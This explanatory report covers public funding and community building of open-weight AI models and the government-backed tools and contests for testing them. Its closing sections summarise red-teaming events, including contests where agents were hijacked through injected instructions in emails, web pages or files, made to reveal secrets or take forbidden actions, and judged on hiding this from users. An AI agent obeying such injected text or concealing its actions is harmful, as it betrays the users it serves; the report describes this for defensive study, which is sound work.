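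The US Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data. In November 2025 an executive order created the department's Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In August 2026 the department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for research in fields such as fusion, materials and biology (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026).

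Arcee AI is building the first model, Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes it as a "trillion-parameter-class" model based on the next generation of the company's Trinity models. Another start-up, Reflection AI, had already agreed in May to provide open-weight models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection AI told Axios that scientific discovery is impossible on a closed model. That goes too far, because many scientists use closed models every day, but a laboratory does need the weights if it wants to keep one version for years or run it on a network with no outside connection.

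According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the company secures the computing power, trains the model and releases it, while the laboratories supply reviewed data, define realistic research tasks, design tests and check the results. This division of labour is unusual for a public programme. In Europe, the public body provides the machines and the company brings the expertise. The partners have not announced any payment to Arcee. The government provides things that are hard to buy, such as records of failed experiments and the time of specialists who can tell whether a result is sound.

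The most original part of the plan is the training environment, a set of "workbenches" that Arcee will build. Each reproduces a real research job with its code, data, tools, logs and half-finished results. One might contain a simulation that stopped partway through and an old program in Fortran, a language still common in scientific computing. The model attempts the job, and automatic checks or human experts score the attempt. The training program then uses reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, to adjust the weights so that successful approaches become more likely. Published papers seldom record dead ends, so a model trained on papers alone gets little practice in recovering from them.

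The U.S. Department of Energy is asking outsiders for scientific text and code for the earlier stages of training, and for worked examples, tasks, scoring rules and tests for post-training. It particularly wants "held-out" tests, which the developers keep out of the training data so that the model cannot memorise the answers. Outside groups can also offer their own open-weight models or fine-tune the Genesis models for a particular field. Universities, companies, scientific non-profits and research organisations may all apply, and applicants do not need to have trained a large model before.

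Applicants first send only a description of their material. The department and its partners then check its scientific fit, rights and handling requirements, the readiness of experts and tests, and technical feasibility before making a final selection. Contributors keep ownership and set the terms of use. In return for their material, they get early access to the model for evaluation and credit in the technical report, but the department has not offered to pay them.

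The timetable favoured groups that had their material ready. The application portal opened in early August, and the first deadline for training data was 14 August. Selected contributors had until 28 August to deliver. A university that needed a lawyer to confirm who owned its data could easily have missed both dates. The department expects new deadlines every three months, which should help, although later contributions will probably go into later models.

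This initiative requires less openness than OMAI. The release of Genesis-Science-1 will include the weights, a technical report and public examples from the workbenches, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*. The department has not promised to publish the training data, and could hardly do so because each contributor sets the terms for its own material. This arrangement lets the builders use data that would never appear in a fully open dataset, but outside researchers will be unable to check whether a particular result was in the training data.

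Arcee promised the model's release before the end of 2026. As of early December, neither Arcee nor the department appears to have published it, so the programme has so far mainly produced a way for scientists to contribute.

### Contests and subsidies in South Korea and India

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to develop national models with public support. It is eliminating teams in stages, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. The three remaining teams had each published the weights of a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and SK Telecom's had 519 billion. In five months, the contest had produced open-weight models of a size that the EU's contest has yet to deliver, although large companies with substantial resources of their own led two of the three teams.

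Naver lost its place partly because the image-processing part of its model reused trained weights from Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry wanted models trained from scratch. This rule is strange for a programme that produces open models, since their main attraction is normally that others can reuse the weights. It makes sense only if the ministry wants Korean companies to be able to train every part of a model themselves.

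India's government subsidises computing time through the IndiaAI Mission and selects companies that use it to build national models. In April 2025 the government promised the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 H100 processors for six months. If Sarvam received all of them for the full period, it had about 18 million GPU-hours, twice the estimate for EUROPA. In March 2026 Sarvam published the weights of models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence. The Indian approach lets a start-up reach a size that the EU contest requires for entry.

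### Canada's bet on software for using models

The Canadian government is backing a project to make existing open models easier to use. Mozilla and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, announced it in September 2026. Mozilla describes the planned product as a free package that a hospital, charity or small manufacturer could install on its own machines. A manufacturer might use it to search its manuals and past project files without sending them to an outside company.

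The package has two parts. One is a published standard for how the components connect, so that an organisation can replace one model or search tool with a better one. The other is a working version that follows the standard and controls who can see which data. Mozilla argues that many organisations can download a model but lack the engineers to turn it into a reliable service. In its developer survey, 79% of those adding AI features used open models, but only 53% of teams reached production. If the lack of engineers is the main obstacle, a national model would do little for these organisations, and Canada's money may help more of them.

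Mozilla provided the first $5 million, and the Canadian hardware company Hypertec promised another $1 million for the first year. Mila was still negotiating the federal contribution when the partners announced the project. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said only that it was "in the tens of millions", according to BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026). Mila received a separate $36 million from the Québec government in February for its AI research in general.

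### Money promised and money spent

Current AI, a non-profit fund launched at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, mixes public and private money. France provided €100 million, and other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that commitments had passed $400 million by July 2026 and that the fund's goal is to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, calls the backers "funders" because they expect no financial return. Nearly a year and a half after its launch, the fund had only just begun spending.

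Such delays are common enough that headline sums are a poor guide to what builders have received:

| Programme | Public support announced | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI Grand Challenge | €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours for four winners, plus a fifth award | Prizes awarded; Tilde has published its model |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | Winner chosen; model due in 2027 |
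| OMAI | $75 million from the NSF | Multi-year project in progress |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Data, tasks and expert review, with no cash sum announced | Release promised by the end of 2026 |
| Mila and Mozilla | "Tens of millions" from Canada | Under negotiation in September |
| Current AI | €100 million from France | Spending had begun by July |

Computing time is harder to value than cash because a team may not use it all, and EuroHPC, which offers "up to" 2.5%, can provide less. Private contributions should also be treated separately. Nvidia's $77 million makes OMAI twice as large as it would be with the NSF's grant alone, and Nvidia also sells the chips on which most open models run.

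The largest sum, which is also the furthest from being spent, is for a European Future AI Lab. European countries have agreed to set up the lab with companies, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, a thousand times the cash that the four winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge shared.

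## How communities build a model together

The contests and grants of 2024 to 2026 mostly supported single companies or institutes. In 2021, France had instead given supercomputer time to BigScience, a research project open to almost anyone who could contribute. Its participants built BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, released in July 2022. BLOOM is long out of date, but its builders recorded in unusual detail how hundreds of people worked on one large model.

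### How BigScience worked

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which runs a model-hosting site, and two French public bodies, GENCI and IDRIS. GENCI buys France's research supercomputers, and IDRIS runs one of them, Jean Zay, which had nearly 2,700 GPUs. At the time, companies were training almost all very large language models in private. EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China doing such work, according to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022).

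The organisers sent 200 to 300 personal invitations and then opened the project to everyone. More than 1,200 people registered. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), written by seven of the organisers, traces a direct contribution to the released work for 365 of them. The 308 whose location was known lived in 38 countries. Linåker and colleagues repeat the more familiar figure of over 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations, which probably includes people who signed up and did little. The count of 365 may miss some people who only joined discussions, but it is a better guide to how many people built something.

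The project started with ten working groups and ended with thirty, because participants could set up new ones. Some groups chose the architecture or kept the training program running, while others studied privacy law, carbon emissions or historical texts. The chairs held a call every two weeks, and participants held most other discussions in writing so that people in distant time zones could follow them. Groups tried to decide by consensus.

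When a group had not settled a question as a deadline approached, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to it. Between 12 and 45 people worked on BigScience full-time, and the company's chief scientific officer had the final say. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without those resources. They also concede that a far smaller team could have trained a multilingual model with a few of the technical groups and an existing collection of web pages. The organisers recruited widely because they wanted more people to shape the model and examine its effects.

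### Choosing the data

The data groups assembled a training set called ROOTS, with 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets in 46 human and 13 programming languages. They began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any three fluent speakers could then add another if they chose its sources and guided its processing. Software that sorts web pages by language often mislabels text in smaller languages, and a team with no speakers of those languages will not notice.

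Volunteers listed 252 sources, many of them at hackathons run with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. For each language, fluent speakers adjusted the filters that remove spam and garbled text.

This care could not make up for a shortage of text. ROOTS has 485 gigabytes of English, about 30% of the total, but only 170 kilobytes (roughly the length of a novella) of Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia. The volunteers' sources also provided too little text overall, so 38% of the training set came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web pages.

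BigScience kept the datasets apart until late in the process so that it could trace each text and respect its owner's terms. It asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission. It could redistribute only 223 of the 498 datasets, and invited researchers to apply for access to the rest. The participants had designed an international body to govern such data, but could not set it up before training had to begin.

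### The training run

Le Scao and colleagues report that BLOOM trained for about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 processors and used 1.08 million GPU-hours. It processed 366 billion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) = 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B has about a twentieth of BLOOM's parameters but took roughly 40% more computation to train, because it trained on far more text. The BLOOM team trained its model on only about two tokens per parameter, which was normal when the team planned it. During training, other researchers published evidence that large models should train on much more text. The BLOOM team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text, but it would have had to start again to change the model's size.

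BLOOM's training run went fairly smoothly. One or two processors failed each week, but spare machines took over, and the program saved a checkpoint every three hours. The worst problems came earlier, when trial runs of a 104-billion-parameter model became unstable and never recovered. The engineers suspected the cause was a number format that could not represent very large values, so they used a different one for BLOOM.

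Trials like these used a lot of computing. Judging by carbon emissions, the final run accounted for only about 37% of the project's computing on Jean Zay, so a grant that covered that run alone would have been much too small.

### The licence and later use

BigScience's legal and ethics groups drafted a Responsible AI License for the model. It forbids uses such as giving medical advice or predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and anyone who shares a modified version must apply the same restrictions to it. Since nobody could monitor the downloaded copies, compliance depended largely on users' good faith.

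After pre-training, the team fine-tuned BLOOM to follow instructions in many languages and released the result as BLOOMZ. This work built on more than 2,000 prompts that volunteers had written for existing English datasets. But BLOOM's size made it hard to use. One trial service needed 16 GPUs, far more than most of BLOOM's contributors could have afforded.

BigScience produced at least 16 papers and led to BigCode, a similar collaboration on models for programming. A BigScience organiser told Linåker and colleagues that contributors later took the project's code and methods to companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and that Hugging Face used what it had learned to improve its own tools.

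### Which work volunteers can share

BigScience is one of the 14 projects in that study. To find projects, the researchers listed the 250 most downloaded text models on Hugging Face that people had adapted from popular base models. Community-driven projects were missing from the list, so they added some they already knew. The interviews usually lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and a second researcher reviewed how the first had classified each transcript. The main themes had stopped changing after ten interviews, but the team did seven more for variety. The interviewees spoke for their projects, so the study is better evidence of how organisers see collaboration than of why volunteers leave.

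The study found collaboration in six areas:

| Area | What outsiders can contribute | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Adapted versions, expert advice | Few people have trained a large model |
| Data | Texts, translations, labels | Copyright, and the cost of careful work |
| Software | Fixes and new features | Specialist knowledge, and tools that only work on one laboratory's machines |
| Evaluation | Test questions, especially in their own languages | Agreeing on common standards |
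| Computing | Time on public or company machines | Few institutions have enough to share |
| Non-technical work | Documentation, teaching, user feedback | Keeping people involved |

Before a model's release, a small group usually does most of the work, with help from chosen partners. Post-training is also mostly private, although some developers share early versions with trusted testers. More people take part after release, when anyone can fine-tune the model or report its failures.

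Pre-training is hard to share because there is only one run. In ordinary open-source software, many programmers can try changes on their own computers, and the maintainers accept the good ones. A change to a training run affects everything the model learns afterwards, and the team may need days of expensive computing to find out whether it helped. The team also makes most of the big decisions, such as the model's size and the mixture of data, before the run starts. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that even the training set is too large for most people to download and store at home.

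Several groups can share some of the preparation. BigScience's groups compared possible designs on models with 1.3 billion parameters, though they could not be sure the results would hold at 176 billion.

Work on data, tests and fine-tuning is much easier to divide among contributors, because someone labelling Polish text does not have to wait for someone labelling Thai. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a 101-language project organised by Cohere's non-profit arm. In Poland, members of the SpeakLeash Foundation's community gave over 60,000 answers in surveys about toxic language, while a small internal team trained the foundation's models. One of the foundation's developers said few other people in Poland had the expertise.

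Once a dataset is finished, others can also use it without further coordination. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published one for post-training, and within three months outside developers had used it on more than 130 models. However, a project that accepts text from strangers has to guard against people who deliberately add harmful examples.

### EleutherAI and Marin

EleutherAI, a non-profit with a small staff and a large public chat server, does not try to run everything by consensus. Thousands of people rely on its testing software, so the core team decides what goes into it and tries not to break existing work. Volunteers can start their own research projects on the server. When someone suggests an idea the staff have no time for, the staff may ask that person to lead it.

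An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that running BigScience by committee had taken a great deal of time and produced compromises instead of agreement. BigScience had promised its participants a voice, which meant some slowness. But the criticism is consistent with the organisers' own survey, in which participants wanted "a bit more steering". Only 24 people answered the survey, so it is weak evidence.

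Marin is more like a professional laboratory that works in public. It began at Stanford University and joined Open Athena, a non-profit, in 2025. Outsiders are invited to propose new designs or datasets. But according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one engineer ran most of the training of the 32-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2025, with advice from a few doctoral students. Google supplied the chips and had a reason to advertise their reliability, but the post openly describes what went wrong.

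Partway through the run, the model's error kept jumping. After several repairs failed, the engineer moved the learned weights into a slightly different architecture, and the jumps stopped. Near the end, the team found that some test material had leaked into the mathematics data, so it cleaned the data and repeated the last phase. The finished model beat Ai2's earlier Olmo 2 on 32 of 42 tests and roughly matched Olmo 3, though Olmo 3 was better at mathematics and code. These decisions had to come from someone following the run closely, and a large committee would probably have been slower.

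Marin has since grown quickly, from one full-time employee to ten, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). In October 2026 it released Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters that uses about 2 billion for each token. In *Post-Training in the Open* (2026), Feuer judges Snowball about as good as the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. He explains that open projects lack good public data for reinforcement learning, while some start-ups buy such data privately.

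Pre-training Snowball took little compute. For 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 86,000 GPU-hours on H100-class processors. The true number of hours is probably higher, because mixture-of-experts models tend to use processors less efficiently. Still, the UK Builder Fund has 160,000 GPU-hours in total, so a fund of that size could cover pre-training a useful model if one expert team received all of it.

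Marin's newest model is much larger, with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pre-training on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November, nearly four weeks ahead of schedule. By the formula, the run took about 1.8 million GPU-hours on H100-class processors, a fifth of the estimated award for EUROPA, which plans a model of about the same size for 2027. Marin has not yet shown that it can post-train a model this large.

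The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing time for that run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Because of this gift, Marin did not need a public programme, but few community projects will find such a rich donor. The next run will depend on another gift or some other source of computing.

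Before the run, the team published a forecast of the model's score on a standard test of how well it predicts text. An earlier Marin model with 129 billion parameters had come within 1% of a similar forecast. Such forecasts would also let a public funder check during a run whether the builders understood what they were doing.

### Who decides, who gets credit and who answers for faults

Whoever pays the staff and controls access to the machines usually keeps the power to decide. At BigScience, that was Hugging Face, and only its employees dealt with the operators of Jean Zay. The working groups still made real choices about languages, data sources and the licence, but they had much less influence over the training run.

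Credit was more evenly spread. The paper on BLOOM names the project as its author, lists the major contributors first, then lists people by task, including those who found data, wrote prompts or organised meetings. This matters to volunteers, most of whom were unpaid and some of whom hoped for a publication or a job. It also recognises data work, which many projects undervalue.

Responsibility for faults was much less clear. BigScience never became a legal entity, so company employees could join without their managers' formal approval, but the project could not hire people or pay for the right to use a text. Someone harmed by BLOOM's output would also have had no BigScience organisation to complain to. Hugging Face could correct the files on its site, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

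Tan and colleagues argue that volunteer groups cannot reliably sustain safety work such as red teaming and monitoring after release. They want public institutions to host and maintain open models. Their conclusion is not surprising, since several of them work for organisations that promote public AI. But BigScience's dependence on Hugging Face's staff supports their point about steady funding.

A public funder can require a named organisation to take responsibility. In OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded German project, ten organisations signed up to defined tasks, and the technical university in Dresden evaluated the models. AI Singapore, based at a university, requires written agreements for most outside contributions. Such contracts make it easier to find out who was responsible for a mistake, but they also put off the kind of casual volunteers who made BigScience so large.

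Public money can also encourage openness. A developer at Fraunhofer said that training OpenGPT-X's 7-billion-parameter model had taken 800,000 publicly funded GPU-hours, so it was right to give something back to taxpayers. But a grant of computing time also imposes a schedule. To keep to its schedule, BigScience had to work on data governance and data collection at the same time, although the governance work should have guided the collection.

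Public programmes offer little support after a model is trained, when users begin to find its faults. Akiki and colleagues advise future projects to fund coordinators early. Masakhane decided to hire a community manager because its volunteers kept moving on to other jobs.

### How well the word "community" fits

Most people who use open models do not belong to a collaboration like BigScience. Research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. The site hosts about two million models, so that 1% is still about 20,000, and many of the others are probably experiments that nobody expected to be popular. Automated programs that repeatedly download the same model also inflate the count. The figure shows that use is very concentrated, but it is weaker evidence of how many people do useful work.

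The rapid turnover of users is more damaging to the idea of a community. Users mostly ask for help, documentation or wider access, and seldom improve a model before moving on to the next one.

Even organised projects have far more members than contributors. About 30% of those who registered for BigScience made a contribution that its organisers could trace. SpeakLeash has around 100 active members on its chat server and more than 3,500 passive ones. That may be healthy, since people can learn by watching, but funders should not measure labour by membership.

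The few hundred people who built BLOOM are a community, and so are the smaller groups that maintain EleutherAI's software or collect text in a neglected language. Their work is easy to miss in download statistics. A funder choosing from Linåker and colleagues' original list of 250 popular models would have found no community-driven ones.

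## Shared tools and public events for testing models

Contributors can divide up testing more easily than pre-training. Governments support testing by funding free software for it and by backing events where outsiders try to make models fail. Developers of closed models benefit from both, but small teams that release open models need them more, since few can afford their own testing staff.

### How a test runs in Inspect

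The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models, published its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 under an open-source licence. It now develops Inspect with the company Meridian Labs, and more than 240 people have contributed, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial.

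According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, every test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer grades it. For a factual question, the solver can send the question and collect the reply. An agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out a job, needs a more complex solver. This solver gives the agent an isolated computer, lets it run commands and read the results, and stops when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. In one of UK AISI's examples, the agent has to find a piece of text hidden on the computer, and the scorer checks whether the answer contains that text.

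The tester then chooses a model. Inspect connects to more than 20 online providers and can run an open-weight model on the tester's own machine, so the same test can compare open and closed models. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score. Inspect can use a model to grade longer answers, but the default grader is the model being tested. A careful tester would choose a different grader, or use several and measure how often they agree.

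Suppose a model attempts 70 tasks once each and solves 42 of them, or 60%. A different 70 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error (SE) estimates the size of that variation, where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 70) = 0.059

The standard error is therefore about 5.9 percentage points. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval, a margin of error that remains reliable with few tasks, for tasks that a model either passes or fails. Here the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 71%. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many tasks.

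A margin this wide makes comparisons easy to misread. Suppose a second model solves 49 of the 70 tasks, or 70%. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +26 points, so the models might be equally good. But both models attempted the same tasks, and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) recommends comparing them task by task, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. If the second model solved eight tasks that the first one missed, and missed only one that the first one solved, the interval narrows to between 2 and 18 points, so the second model is probably better.

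Model outputs are also partly random, so the same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Inspect can repeat the whole set of tasks and average the results for each task. This reduces the effect of randomness, but the test still covers only 70 tasks.

Testers can also combine repeated attempts in other ways, which can give very different results. A model with a 60% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.4^5), but only an 8% chance of solving it all five times (0.6^5). The 99% figure is the relevant one for misuse, because an attacker can keep trying, while the 8% figure is relevant to a hospital that needs the right answer every time.

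Inspect saves the model's name, the settings, and every task, answer and score in a log. If someone later corrects a score, the log can keep the original score, the editor's name and the reason for the change, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Testers can publish their logs as a web page, where readers can see whether a model failed a task or the testing software broke down.

### Who adds tests and who checks them

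UK AISI started Inspect Evals, a companion collection of tests for Inspect, with the charity Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Abbas and colleagues, who maintained it, organised volunteer engineers into groups of five to ten that worked for five weeks under a project manager. Each volunteer chose a published test, wrote a plan for rebuilding it in Inspect, and had the manager and another volunteer review the work. UK AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers.

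A rebuilt test had to give a leading model a score within 5% of the published result. Running a whole test can be expensive, so contributors often used a random 10–20% of the questions or stopped after spending $100. With 100 questions and a true score of 60%, a correctly rebuilt test's score would be off by more than 5 percentage points about three times in ten by chance. Maintainers therefore also read the logs to check that the tools worked and someone could complete the tasks. For tests of agents, UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires proof that a person or a leading model has completed at least one task.

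By 2026 the collection had more than 120 evaluations, too many to maintain as one software package. Since 8 May, contributors have kept new tests in their own online repositories and submitted a short file that points to a fixed version of the code, as Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains. A program checks that the code is public, the version exists and the test is not already registered. Anthropic's model Claude then reads the code to check that the test can run, matches its description and does not contain anything dangerous, such as instructions to steal passwords. Contributors can appeal against Claude's decision, and a human maintainer can overrule it.

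Most other quality checks only inform users and don't block registration, so a registered test may run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Claude also has a slight conflict of interest as a reviewer, because people may use the tests to compare Claude with its rivals.

### Other testing software

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is older than Inspect and better suited to measuring a base model's knowledge. In many of its multiple-choice tests, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and selects the most likely one. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so the harness can test models such as Prelude before post-training. Closed services often do not reveal these probabilities.

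The Harness uses published prompts so that different teams can compare results, and its users include Nvidia and Cohere, according to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*. Tan and colleagues call it a de facto industry standard. EleutherAI maintains it with outside contributors, and people from Mistral AI, IBM and Charles University worked on the May 2026 release. The Harness also produced the scores for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard closed in 2025, according to Future AGI's *LM Evaluation Harness Guide*, but the software is still widely used.

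The US standards agency NIST maintains Dioptra, which measures how well machine-learning models withstand attack. A tester might compare an image classifier's accuracy before and after someone has tampered with its training data, then add a defence and measure again. Dioptra records each experiment so that others can repeat it. It is most useful for studying one kind of attack under controlled conditions, and less useful for assessing a chatbot's general abilities.

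Singapore's Project Moonshot is aimed more at companies that build applications on language models. It combines ready-made tests with a chat window where users can send the same message to several models at once and compare the replies. The AI Verify Foundation, which the Singapore government set up, maintains it. A company could use Moonshot to test both a language model and the finished customer-service assistant it has built on that model, including the instructions and filters it has added.

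### Public red-teaming events

Prepared tests only find the failures their writers thought of. In red teaming, people try to make a model fail or misbehave, and they can try another approach when one doesn't work. Companies usually do this with their own staff or contractors, but since 2023 governments have also backed red-teaming events for outsiders.

In August 2023 the White House supported a contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, provided models. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, participants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks covering problems such as political misinformation and demographic bias. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* reported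 that they found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. Because of the 50-minute limit, the contest doesn't show that the rules would hold against an attacker with more time.

The following year's contest at DEF CON was closer to professional testing. All participants used Inspect to examine one open model, Ai2's OLMo, and reported the flaws they found, as described in CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). A report counted only if the model card did not mention the problem, so participants had to compare the model's behaviour with its developer's description.

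*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot event that NIST opened to all US residents aged 18 or over in autumn 2024. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for a later in-person event. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public events bring in a wider range of testers and help small companies that cannot afford to run their own. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that organised these events, but their argument fits Singapore's experience well.

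Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised its first multi-country red teaming challenge in late 2024. Experts from nine countries tested four models, at least three of them open-weight, for cultural bias by using them as ordinary users would. About 69% of the successful attempts to elicit bias were in regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, although the agency warns that the testers' language skills affected that figure.

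Institutes in 14 countries nominated testers for the second challenge, in January 2026. Each tester had three hours to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications in English and from regional-language versions of the same seven. The applications used two open-weight models. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) concludes that the regional versions were generally more vulnerable, but the results varied by type of attack. Of the four types, two worked clearly more often in regional languages, one worked about equally well, and one worked more often in English. These results support testing in each language.

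Newer contests focus on agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they send emails, change files and run programs. In spring 2025, UK AISI funded a month-long contest with the security company Gray Swan. Participants tried to make agents reveal secrets or take forbidden actions, and they succeeded against every model, according to Gray Swan (2025). UK AISI helped adjust the automatic judging and reviewed appeals by hand. The US government's AI testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, also provided judges.

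That centre is part of NIST and later became CAISI (named CAISSI in its latest notices). It also worked with UK AISI and several companies on a three-week contest, whose results appeared in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants tried to hijack agents through misleading instructions in the emails, web pages or files the agents were reading. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most scenarios, a model also judged whether the agent's final message had hidden the problem from the user, and an attack had to pass both checks.

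The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so that people would not all attack a famous model first. However, participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would usually know much less, so a company cannot use the success rate of about 3% to predict how often its agents will be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the contests are still useful because attackers adapt to defences, while a fixed test becomes out of date.

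The organisers' figures give an idea of each event's size:

| Event | Participants | Models | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 8 | 2,702 submissions from over 165,000 messages |
| NIST pilot, 2024 | 457 | 3 | 30 top scorers eligible for a second event |
| Singapore, 2024 | 54 in person, over 300 online | 4 | 1,335 successes in person |
| UK AISI and Gray Swan, 2025 | Thousands | 22 | 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts |
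| Agent hijacking contest, published 2026 | 464 | 13 | 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts |
| Singapore, 2026 | Over 80 | 2 | Six people solved every task in both languages |

### What open weights add

In all these events, participants only sent messages to the models and saw the responses. Researchers who have a model's weights can also change some of the numbers it calculates while producing an answer and see how the answer changes. This may show, for example, that the model relies on a user's apparent nationality even when it never mentions nationality.

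This kind of work is expensive with large models. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University leads with $9 million from the NSF, lets researchers share such machines. A researcher writes a short program specifying which internal values to read or change, and the project's computers run the model with those instructions and return the results. Many people can use the same running copy. Ordinary online services for open models return only text, so public weights alone would not give most university researchers this access.

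Open weights also make results easier to repeat. Another team can download the same file and confirm that it is identical. Tan and colleagues point out that testers of closed models, by contrast, often cannot verify which version they are using. To get exactly the same answers, the second team also needs the same software, settings and random choices, and sometimes the same type of processor. A copy stored at lower precision may behave differently.

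Developers cannot stop others from testing weights that are already public. NIST lists CAISI's evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and CAISI did not need the developers' permission for these evaluations. Testing downloaded weights does not cover any filters that a developer adds to its own online service, so assessing those filters requires testing the service too.

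Someone with secret test questions can also run them on an open-weight model without showing them to the developer. With a closed model, the tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's service. In March 2026, CAISI (2026) signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with private data, to study ways around this problem. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a model's owner and a test's owner approve a calculation and share only its result. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the software has already worked with a closed model. CAISI hopes such methods will also help researchers use confidential data, such as records of how people work with AI. The agreement does not oblige any developer to accept a test.

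### The hazards of open testing

Questions from a published test can leak into the training data of later models, as happened with Marin 32B. Published logs add to the risk because they contain both the questions and the correct answers. When testers publish logs with Inspect, it adds a file meant to keep search engines from indexing the page, according to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, but a company collecting training data can ignore the file.

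Keeping the questions private is a better remedy. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen (Defense One, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). The programme is starting with image analysis, so it does not yet help most builders of language models. However, outsiders cannot check private tests for wrong answers. A public body could publish a sample of its questions, let outside experts inspect the rest in confidence, and replace them regularly.

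A successful attack from a public contest can help criminals as well as developers. Dziemian and colleagues therefore published the testing software but only 95 of the successful attacks. They gave the participating laboratories the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and gave UK AISI and CAISI everything. Other developers can ask the organisers to test a model but do not receive the attacks. This is a sensible compromise, but it protects users of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen less well. All 95 published attacks had worked on Qwen and failed on the closed models, and nobody can update every downloaded copy.

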